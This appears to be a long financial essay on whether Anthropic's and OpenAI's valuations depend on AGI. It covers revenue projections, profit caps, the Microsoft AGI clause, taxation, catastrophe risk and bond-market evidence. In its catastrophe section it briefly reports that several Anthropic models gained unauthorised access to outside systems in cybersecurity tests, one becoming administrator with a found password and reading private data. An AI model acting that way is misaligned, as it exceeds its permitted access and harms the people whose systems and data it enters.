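Whether Anthropic has to build AGI to repay its shareholders depends on how large it has to become. For an investor who buys at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion and receives no dividends to earn 10% a year for ten years, the company must be worth about $3.9 trillion in 2036 ($1.5 trillion × 1.1^10).

Large, mature technology companies often trade at around 25 times their yearly profit. At that ratio, a valuation of $3.9 trillion requires a yearly profit of about $156 billion. If Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, it needs yearly revenue of about $520 billion. To reach that from $68 billion, its revenue must grow by about 22.5% a year.

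The result is sensitive to each assumption. The table changes them and shows the revenue that Anthropic would need in 2036.

| Assumption | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times earnings, 30% margin | $519 billion | 22.5% |
| Same, but bought at $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading | $605 billion | 24.4% |
| Same as the first row, but the number of shares rises 2% a year | $632 billion | 25.0% |
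| 25 times earnings, 20% margin | $778 billion | 27.6% |
| 15 times earnings, 30% margin | $865 billion | 29.0% |
| 15 times earnings, 20% margin | $1,297 billion | 34.3% |

The third row allows for dilution. If Anthropic issues new shares to pay staff or raise money, each existing share is a smaller part of the company, so the company has to be worth more for the buyer to earn the same return.

Ordinary companies have come close to the path in the first row. Amazon's revenue grew from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022, nearly 24% a year, but it made a small loss in 2022. Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent, grew from $66 billion in 2014 to $350 billion in 2024, about 18% a year, and the company kept 29% of its 2024 revenue as profit. Anthropic would need both roughly Amazon's growth and roughly Alphabet's margin. If it grew only as fast as Alphabet, with a 30% margin, the buyer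 would earn about 6% a year.

That target is very demanding, but it does not obviously require AGI. With inflation at 2.5%, $520 billion in 2036 would be worth about $405 billion in today's money, close to Apple's sales of $416 billion in its 2025 financial year. Anthropic would have to become one of the most successful companies in history, and the price is justified only if that is the average outcome.

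The potential market is large enough without AGI. A commenter on Cahn's essay put the world's annual wages at about $55 trillion and its annual output at $110 trillion. If AI agents well short of AGI raised output by 3% and saved 1% of wages, the gains would be nearly $4 trillion a year. Anthropic's $520 billion would be about 13% of those gains, or just under 1% of world wages. The assumed percentages are guesses, but gains of this size wouldn't require machines to do most of the work.

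But other companies need a share of the same money. An investor who bought into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion needs it to have about $295 billion in annual revenue by 2036 to earn the same return on the same terms. Together the two companies would need more than $800 billion a year, or a fifth of the reader's $4 trillion, before counting any sales by Google, xAI and the Chinese developers. AI could therefore be profitable without AGI but not profitable enough to justify all the developers' valuations.

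Anthropic's current sales are also some evidence that investors' returns may not depend on AGI arriving soon. 华尔街见闻's *生存还是毁灭？* (2026), another report on the Deutsche Bank note, cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and finds that the best agent can fully automate only about 20% of them. AI at that level is far from doing most economically valuable work, but it has been enough to bring Anthropic to $68 billion a year in revenue.

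### How soon the growth has to come

Anthropic needs more revenue sooner than the ten-year calculation suggests. Its compute commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If its revenue grew by a steady 22.5% a year, it would take in roughly $390 billion over that period and owe about $380 billion for computing, leaving almost nothing for staff, marketing or profit.

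In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing power. To keep that ratio, it would need to average about $234 billion a year in revenue over the same period, which requires growth of a little over 50% a year until the end of 2030. Its annual revenue would then exceed $400 billion, and growth of about 3% a year after that would be enough to reach the buyer's target in 2036.

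Anthropic has therefore committed itself to growth much faster than its share price alone requires. It grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, so growing by 50% in a year may not be difficult at first. Sustaining that rate for four years probably requires AI that soon takes on much more work than today's does. Such AI could still fall well short of AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. A Claude that reliably did most programming, bookkeeping and customer service might be enough, even if it could do little in medicine, management or the law.

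Cahn is partly right. Returns at these prices seem to depend on substantial progress within a few years, and a long pause would hurt investors badly. But he assumes that only AGI would be enough, and Anthropic's accounts do not support that.

### Depreciation and falling prices

Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, and the part they charge to each year is its depreciation. By Cahn's method, the 2026 purchases of the five big cloud companies require about $1.6 trillion of sales. That is about $267 billion a year if the equipment stays useful for six years, or $533 billion a year if it lasts only three. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so the true annual figure depends on the mix of assets.

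Chips can keep working for years after better ones have made them poor value. So far, scarcity has prevented much of this loss of value. According to the Deutsche Bank note, the price of a one-year AI chip rental has risen by about a third over the past year, so owners can still earn good money from their existing equipment. If the capacity of new data centres exceeds demand, rental prices could fall just as the largest purchases come into use.

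Anthropic mostly rents its computing power, so the depreciation appears in its suppliers' accounts, but long contracts pass much of the risk back to Anthropic. If computing gets cheaper, it must keep paying the agreed price while a competitor that signs later pays less. Deutsche Bank describes a similar problem in Pakistan, where contracts guarantee payment for decades to coal plants with 3.6 gigawatts of capacity. Rooftop solar has cut the plants' use to below 20%, but the payments continue. At the moment, Anthropic's long contracts are an advantage because they cost much less than computing power at short notice.

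Falling AI prices may be the greater danger. Epoch AI, a research group cited in the same note, estimates that the price of AI at a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year over the past three years. If Anthropic sold only one unchanging model and had to match that decline, usage would have to grow about sixteenfold a year for revenue to grow by 22.5%.

It avoids this by replacing its models with better ones that customers will pay more for. That makes much of its research spending a cost of staying in business, like an airline's spending on new planes. To keep 30% of its revenue as profit after paying 21% tax, it needs an operating margin of about 38%. By its own adjusted measure, which excludes some costs, the margin was about 10% in the first half of 2026. Closing that gap probably requires research costs to grow much more slowly than sales, which is hard while rivals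 are racing to build better models.

Garfinkle (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of the year, more than it spent on serving customers. She thinks AI risks becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose on price alone.

A halt in progress would make that more likely. If models stopped improving, Anthropic could cut its research budget, and its profits would rise for a time. Competitors would then catch up, and prices would fall towards the cost of the computing power. Anthropic could still do well if customers had built their work around Claude and found it hard to switch. Otherwise, even with hundreds of millions of people using its product every day, it could earn too little to justify $1.5 trillion.

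## If AGI arrived, would shareholders keep the gains?

### Competition

Price competition could also wipe out profits if progress reached AGI. Suppose a piece of office work costs $100 when a person does it, and an AI system can do it with $2 of computing power. A company with no rivals could charge almost $100 and keep nearly $98. If a second company had an equally good system, each would have reason to undercut the other until the price was close to $2, and customers would keep almost the whole gain. If the second company's system needed $10 of computing power, the first could charge just under $10 and keep about $8. The first company's profit would therefore depend on how much less its system costs to run than the next-best AI, and hardly at all on the $100 that customers used to pay a person.

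Altman expects several companies to reach AGI. In a letter to staff published in May 2025, he wrote that OpenAI had designed its old structure for a single dominant AGI effort, and that this structure no longer suited "a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025). Customers already seem willing to switch. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra.

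Prices would stay higher if one company automated AI research and pulled away from the others, but its rivals' shares might then be worth very little. Prices would also stay higher if there were too few chips to do all the $2 jobs people wanted, because customers would bid against each other. Much of the gain would then go to the owners of chips and data centres. Anthropic would get some of it, because the contracts that could ruin it if growth stalled have already set the prices it pays for years of computing power.

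The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of technological advances in the United States since 1948, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. But 2% of Korinek's lowest estimate of AGI's global value, $1.25 quadrillion, would be $25 trillion, more than ten times the combined valuations of OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic ($1.5 trillion). Korinek's figure is very speculative, and Google, SpaceX and the chipmakers would take part of the $25 trillion. Still, fierce competition alone does not show that shareholders would keep too little to justify those valuations.

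### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once limited investors' gains by contract. Under the structure it announced in 2019, its first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors would probably get lower limits. Any gains above those limits would belong to the non-profit. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts, and OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values even if investors got nothing.

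Even a cap of 100 times could greatly reduce an early investor's expected return. An investor with a 1% chance of making 1,000 times their money and a 99% chance of losing all of it would get back ten times their stake on average without a cap, but would only break even with one. The cap has no effect if the company is a moderate success, so it mattered mainly in futures where OpenAI built something like AGI. In 2023, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined such a future, in which OpenAI's board pays investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running the company for humanity.

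The cap weakened as OpenAI's need for money grew. OpenAI negotiated it with each investor separately, and *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites press reports that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times within ten years. OpenAI later argued that it needed ordinary shares to raise capital on "conventional terms" like its competitors.

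OpenAI removed the caps on its investors' returns in October 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the non-profit's new stake at about $130 billion, or roughly 26% of the company. Before the change, the non-profit would have received all returns above the caps. Afterwards it could expect about 26 cents of each extra dollar, plus whatever its warrant brought in. Investors therefore have a much better claim on the gains from AGI than they had in 2019.

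### The AGI clause

Microsoft accepted a separate limit when it first invested in OpenAI. Fortune (2019) reports that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

The companies then needed a test for AGI, because the charter's definition was too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. They agreed on the $100 billion profit test in 2023, and The Information reported the details in December 2024. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate $100 billion in profit, which was roughly the maximum total profit to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

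This definition made the clause much less dangerous for Microsoft. OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights just by building a highly intelligent model, because the model also had to be capable of earning enough to pay those investors in full. Some risk remained, since a system might be capable of generating $100 billion long before anyone received the money.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on non-profit law at UCLA, had the opposite worry. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, she asked how the public would find out that AGI had arrived when "all of the for-profit incentive is to say it's not there yet". Both worries were reasonable, because a declaration could have moved a great deal of money from one party to another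 regardless of what the technology could do.

The 2025 revision required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. But verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, as well as its access to confidential research methods if that had not already expired in 2030.

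In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and the payments. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20%, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

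Microsoft has therefore largely escaped the risk that AGI would cancel its investment, and as a major shareholder it would also gain if AGI made OpenAI more valuable. The terms are less attractive for OpenAI's other shareholders, because Microsoft takes its share of revenue before they receive anything. Also, if OpenAI alone built AGI in 2029, Microsoft could apparently keep using the same models in its own products for about three years, which would make it hard for OpenAI to charge monopoly prices.

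### Who decides what Anthropic does with its profits

Anthropic's shareholders face no comparable profit cap, but they cannot make the company pay them. They have little influence because of the founders' special share and the trust's power over the board. Mowshowitz titles his discussion of payouts "There Will Be No Dividends". He also finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would gain more power if enough founders left, so a buyer in 2026 doesn't know who will control the company when large profits arrive.

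The directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests against other people's also gives them wide discretion. Under Delaware law, courts will generally accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no reasonable person could have approved it. If the company built AGI, its directors might keep a dangerous model off the market or sell a medical one cheaply, and shareholders would find either decision hard to challenge. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the shares.

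Shareholders do have some protection. Anthropic states that neither the founders' special share nor the trust's shares carry economic rights, so the people in control cannot use them to pay themselves ahead of everyone else. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will not slow development much unless the whole industry does. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes the reverse danger, that public investors' pressure to beat competitors will increasingly conflict with the company's safety commitments.

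### Taxes and state control

A government could take much of the gain by raising corporate tax, without taking anyone's shares. In the earlier example, an investment of 100 returned 300 if AGI arrived and 60 if it didn't. Suppose those returns are after the current 21% US corporate tax, and Congress responds to AGI by raising the rate to 50%. If the payoff shrinks in line with after-tax profit, the 300 becomes about 190, and the investor needs a 31% chance of AGI to break even, up from 17%. The rate would have to reach about 74% to reduce the payoff to 100, at which point the investor would only break even if AGI were certain.

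Governments would have strong reasons to tax AI profits more heavily. They now raise much of their revenue from wages, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that wages would gradually lose their central role as labour's share of income fell. The paper also predicts that inequality would rise unless governments act. Everyone is born with the ability to work, it argues, but a small minority owns most capital, and AI services have even fewer owners.

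Stopping automation would be an expensive way to protect workers. In an optimistic scenario, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that eliminating automation lowers consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by 39%. A government that accepted these results would do better to allow automation and redistribute the proceeds, part of which would be shareholders' profits.

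Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. In the United States, a formal takeover might not be the worst outcome for shareholders, since the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, normally its market value at the time. Shareholders would still lose any later gains.

Shareholders can fare worse when the state takes control of a company but leaves the shares in private hands. The US government rescued the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and in 2012 it changed the terms of the rescue so that nearly all their profits went to the Treasury. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' claim that the regulator had exceeded its powers.

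Anthropic has already had a costly dispute with the government. In February 2026, after it refused to allow the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June to argue against an export control. By then, the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other suppliers.

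A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic, but an appeal panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic's prospectus warns of more "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A company with AGI would matter far more to national security than Anthropic does now, so state control seems a more realistic threat to shareholders than outright seizure.

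### Catastrophe

Anthropic's warning about "existential risks", quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), describes concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could endanger humanity if companies developed and ran it without appropriate safeguards. The prospectus gives no probability, but Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

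The risk of human extinction gives investors little reason to choose other assets over AI shares, because cash and government bonds would become worthless too. A smaller disaster that ruined the AI companies but spared the rest of the economy would matter much more to that choice.

Anthropic's shareholders could lose everything after a catastrophic AI incident. The company says that a single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may be unable to cover one. Anthropic would have to pay any uninsured damages from its own assets. Its customers might leave, while some of its computing contracts would still require minimum payments. Mills notes that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, forcing it to repay debts early and threatening its access to computing power.

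Minor incidents have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then accessed a person's private information. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that harm to outsiders could eventually become a cost to shareholders. Anthropic warns that plaintiffs may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court.

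Even with taxes and disasters included, shareholders' gains depend mostly on how valuable AGI is. Suppose AI developers captured the $25 trillion calculated above, a tax took half of it, and a disaster left shareholders with nothing in a quarter of the futures with AGI. If AGI arrived, shareholders would still receive an average of about $9.4 trillion, four times the combined valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies received all of it, a 25% chance of AGI would justify their valuations even if the shares were worthless without it. But if AGI were worth a tenth of Korinek's lowest figure, the valuations would not be justified even if AGI were certain to arrive.

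### AI shares as insurance for workers

AGI might also shift income from workers to owners of capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share of income in the United States fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. It estimates that further automation would lower that share again but raise average wages, because total output would grow faster than workers' share of it shrank.

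The results of economists' models often depend on how easily AI can replace workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share of income falls whenever the elasticity of substitution is above one, meaning that if AI became 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms would increase their use of AI relative to labour by more than 1%. Wages can still rise in that model as long as AI isn't too close a substitute for people.

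Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that wages could rise forever if there were always enough tasks too complex for machines, but would collapse if machines could do everything people can. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that once machines could fully replace workers, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and inequality would keep growing unless governments taxed capital.

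If they are right, a worker might buy AI shares as insurance. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI takes her job, and that she would then value an extra dollar three times as highly. Shares that turn 100 into 150 if AGI arrives and 60 if it doesn't lose money on average, because their expected value is 87. But weighted by how much the money would help her, they are worth 0.3 × 3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = 177. Keeping the 100 in cash is worth 0.3 × 3 × 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 160, if cash holds its value.

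The shares work as insurance only if they pay more after AGI than cash would. If shares bought for 100 paid back only 100 after AGI, cash would do just as well with AGI and better without it. So the insurance argument is no reply to a critic who has shown that AGI would leave shareholders with no more than they paid.

A larger share of income for capital also doesn't guarantee a larger share for AI companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the past rise in capital's share came from housing and from firms' power to charge high prices. After AGI, the gains might again go to landowners, or to whoever controls energy and minerals. A fund that owned many kinds of assets would be safer insurance than shares in one developer.

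Most workers could not afford enough shares to replace their wages. At a 5% annual return, a worker earning $60,000 would need $1.2 million after AGI. If the shares rose 50%, that would mean buying $800,000 of them now. A $10,000 holding would grow to $15,000, or three months' pay. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* similarly concludes that abundance might not protect poor households without broad ownership or transfers.

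### Would money still matter?

AGI could make software, medical advice and many manufactured goods extremely cheap, but it would not create more land in central London. People would still compete for scarce things like this, and those with more money would usually get them. Korinek and Suh found that resources nobody can produce more of could hold back growth and worsen the fall in wages. Money would lose its purpose only if nothing people wanted were scarce, or if governments or machines distributed scarce things in some other way, and OpenAI's definition of AGI implies neither.

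The idea that money would be useless after AGI also supports the critics less than it appears to. If it were true, investors would have no reason to care about gains or losses in that future, so AGI would not give them a second way to lose. They should judge the shares only by what they would return without AGI. However likely AGI was, shares that would turn 100 into 60 without it would be a bad purchase, and shares that would turn 100 into 120 might be a good one.

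The dilemma doesn't depend on such an extreme claim. Even if shareholders still needed money for things like rent, competition and taxes could leave them with a poor return.

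## Do investors and markets expect AGI?

In online debates about AI timelines, some people treat the investment as evidence. They argue that if investors can profit only through AGI, then professionals with a lot of money at stake must think AGI is fairly likely.

The first premise of that argument is probably false. Anthropic could repay investors who buy at its listing price if its yearly revenue reached about $520 billion by 2036, which does not obviously require AGI. Sceptics reply that most investors and analysts value AI as a large but ordinary advance in software, useful for office work, programming and customer service. Deutsche Bank's October 2026 note partly fits that description, since the bank takes superintelligence seriously but leaves it out of its base case for AI investment. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank also spoke of a productivity boom when he suggested in August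 2026 that AI might explain rising bond yields (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

An investor can also think AGI is very unlikely and still pay for a small chance of it. Lovely's estimate of OpenAI's value after AGI is so high that a chance of under 3% was enough to justify the company's $852 billion valuation.

The investment is weak evidence that AGI is near. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. She thinks AI companies would have a 90% chance of attracting this much money if AGI were near, and a 60% chance if it were not. Learning about the investment should then raise her estimate to about 27%. If investors had refused to fund the companies, her estimate should have fallen to about 6%, which is a larger change.

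The prices of private companies are an especially poor guide to average opinion. An investor who thinks a company is overvalued can stay out of a venture round but usually can't bet against the company, so the most optimistic buyers set the price. Since Anthropic listed in November, sceptics have been able to bet against it by borrowing its shares and selling them.

### The interest rate test

Government bonds provide a test of whether investors expect AGI that does not depend on which company builds it or how much its shareholders keep. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people have little reason to save if they expect to be either much richer or dead soon. If either belief were common, borrowers would compete for a smaller pool of savings, and real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would rise.

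The standard equation for this is:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (the extra return people want just for waiting a year), δ is the yearly risk of death, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The parameter γ measures how much people dislike consuming a lot in one year and little in another. Chow and colleagues count the risk of death as part of impatience, but separating the two makes the effect of extinction easier to see.

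The equation comes from asking what interest rate would make someone indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. If she lends it, she gets back 1 + r dollars. She values each of those dollars less than a dollar today for three reasons:

- She is impatient, so she divides its value by 1 + ρ.
- She may not live to spend it, so she multiplies by 1 − δ.
- She will be richer and need it less, so she divides by (1 + g)^γ.

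She is indifferent when (1 + r)(1 − δ) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ. When the rates are small, this is approximately the sum above.

Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year (ρ = 1%), see no risk of extinction (δ = 0), and each percentage point of growth adds one point to the real interest rate (γ = 1). Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 5% risk of extinction each year, the rate would be about 8%. Good and bad outcomes from AGI therefore both raise real rates, but they move share prices in opposite directions.

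There is some evidence for both effects. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Using surveys of forecasters in many countries, Chow and colleagues also found that, on average, each extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about half a point higher. But expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates.

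In an earlier essay on the same argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the equation to calculate what real rates should be under different timelines for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They assumed it would either raise growth to 30% a year or, with a 15% chance, kill everyone. The table shows how much each forecast would add to the 30-year real rate.

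| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never exceeded 5% in their data. They concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the prospect of transformative AI within ten years.

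### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since then. The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield (the yearly return to a buyer who holds them to the end) directly measures the real rate. The ten-year yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026), 2.95% in early December 2026. The 30-year yield had passed 3% by August, as 金融界 reported in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026).

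The equation is a poor guide to the level of rates. Chow and colleagues' model gave 2.8% for 2022 even with no chance of transformative AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. So although the ten-year rate matches the 3% that the equation gives for ordinary growth of 2%, this doesn't show that markets expect ordinary growth. Changes in the rate are more informative than its level.

Suppose AGI either arrives in three years and raises growth from 2% to 30%, or does not arrive within ten years. With the same values as before, a dollar paid by a bond in ten years is worth about 74 cents today if AGI doesn't arrive, but only 14 cents if it does, because people will be so much richer by then. The bond's price is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and the real interest rate can be calculated from that price.

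| Chance of AGI in three years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 17.5% |

The real rate has risen by about 1.35 points since 2022. If AI had caused all of that rise, the implied chance would be roughly 15%, and if it had caused a fifth, about 3%. These aren't strict limits, because other forces, such as heavy saving by ageing populations, could be holding rates down. But if most investors shared Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years and expected it to bring 30% growth, real rates should be many times higher than they are.

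The table also shows why share prices can appear to reflect a chance of AGI when bond yields don't. A 5% chance of AGI adds about 0.4 percentage points to the ten-year real rate, which would be hard to detect among the other things that move bond yields. But a 5% chance that a company will be worth $20 trillion can account for two thirds of its price if it is valued at $1.5 trillion today. The price of AI shares may therefore depend heavily on AGI even if almost no one expects it.

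### What else is raising rates

Governments and companies are both borrowing heavily. Robertson (2026) says in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real rates in major economies are the highest in more than a decade. 金融界 puts this year's US budget deficit at about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of national output. It also reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025.

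Borrowing by AI companies can raise interest rates even if lenders do not believe in AGI, because companies that want more money have to offer lenders better terms. Such a rise is evidence of what the companies plan to build, but not of what savers expect.

Strategists at the bank ING estimated that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). They attributed most of that fifth to expectations of growth rather than to borrowing, and thought inflation and government deficits mattered more than AI. However, Chinn found in *Is It Real?* (2026) that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February came from real rates, which limits how much inflation can explain.

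If hopes for AI were keeping yields high, yields should drop when those hopes fade and AI shares fall. That seems to have happened in mid-October, when the ordinary ten-year yield fell to 5.10% during an AI scare, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). But when AI shares fell again in early November, long-term yields barely moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as a sign that deficits, rather than hopes for AI, were keeping yields high. He had already defended that view in August with data on national saving and investment.

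Two episodes are too few to settle the question, and frightened investors also buy government bonds for safety, which lowers yields whatever they think about growth. If ING's estimate is roughly right, markets have become somewhat more optimistic about AI but are still far less optimistic than the companies' leaders.

### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi looked more directly for the effect of AI news in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026). In the updated version, they studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should rise if investors learn from a release that AI is progressing faster than they thought.

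Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain this by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes as large as the real ones would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. For a window of 30 trading days the figure was 13%, too high to rule out luck.

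They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. Forecasters' median date for AGI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17 that seemed to bring AGI closer. The S&P 500 index and Nvidia's shares showed no clear reaction to either group.

In a simple economic model, these results imply that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is easy to believe. Thirty releases with the first effect would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, most of a rich country's normal growth.

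One possible explanation is that investors do expect faster growth and think it will make the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, points out that growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. It estimates that 0.1 percentage points of extra annual productivity growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and, if markets fully took this into account, lower yields on ordinary government bonds by about 0.7 percentage points.

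Unequal gains could also lower yields. If AGI made the owners of AI companies rich and left workers afraid for their wages, the workers might save more and buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, who found in a model of this kind that the safe interest rate could fall to nearly zero even as growth rose from 2% to 11%. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that wealthy people's saving decisions matter most in the bond market and that growth of 30% a year could not happen without benefiting people widely.

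Economists' models can give opposite answers to this question. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that people's wealth before AGI would determine their share of the gains afterwards. In the model, households then competed to accumulate wealth, and one-year interest rates rose to between 10% and 16%. Low real rates are therefore good evidence against AGI only if its gains would be shared fairly widely, or if people are already competing for them.

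A later test casts doubt on whether the fall in yields has much to do with AI progress. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. With both types pooled, the effect was roughly zero.

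Open and closed models use similar technology, so if investors were only learning how close AGI is, yields should move the same way for both. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely. With so few releases to study, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

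Some professional investors take the original result seriously. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, cites it as a reason to think AI could lower real rates in the near to medium term, even if it eventually raises growth. If many bond traders reason this way, good news about AI might not raise real rates for years.

### Huang's announcement

On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that when US markets reopened two days later, Nvidia fell 2%, CoreWeave rose 15% and SoftBank rose 2%. When Huang said something similar on a podcast in March, Nvidia fell 0.3%.

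Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the market was in fact responding. The shares that rose belonged to companies that depend heavily on OpenAI, and Astra had given OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year. On that reading, investors were reacting to OpenAI taking the lead and would have done much the same if nobody had mentioned AGI.

Investors have good reasons to ignore Huang's statement. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, so he gains if people believe him. His standard was also low, at least in March, when he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Halperin, one of the economists behind the interest rate test, had just spent three hours supervising an OpenAI model while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. He told Roytburg that AI had not reached AGI by a stricter standard.

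Share prices might in principle also have stayed flat because investors already believed that AGI had arrived or was about to, since prices move only when opinions change. But if the market had long expected explosive growth, real interest rates should have been very high before Huang wrote anything.

By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real interest rates. If investors believed Altman and Amodei's talk of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. Halperin and his co-authors found a smaller effect in past data, half a point for each point of growth, but even that would add four points to real rates if growth rose from 2% to 10%.

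Higher rates would also push down share prices. If the real rate rose from 3% to 10%, a profit expected in ten years would be worth about half as much today. So a company's shares could fall on news of AGI if its expected profits rose too little to make up for this.

### Could the bond market be missing AGI?

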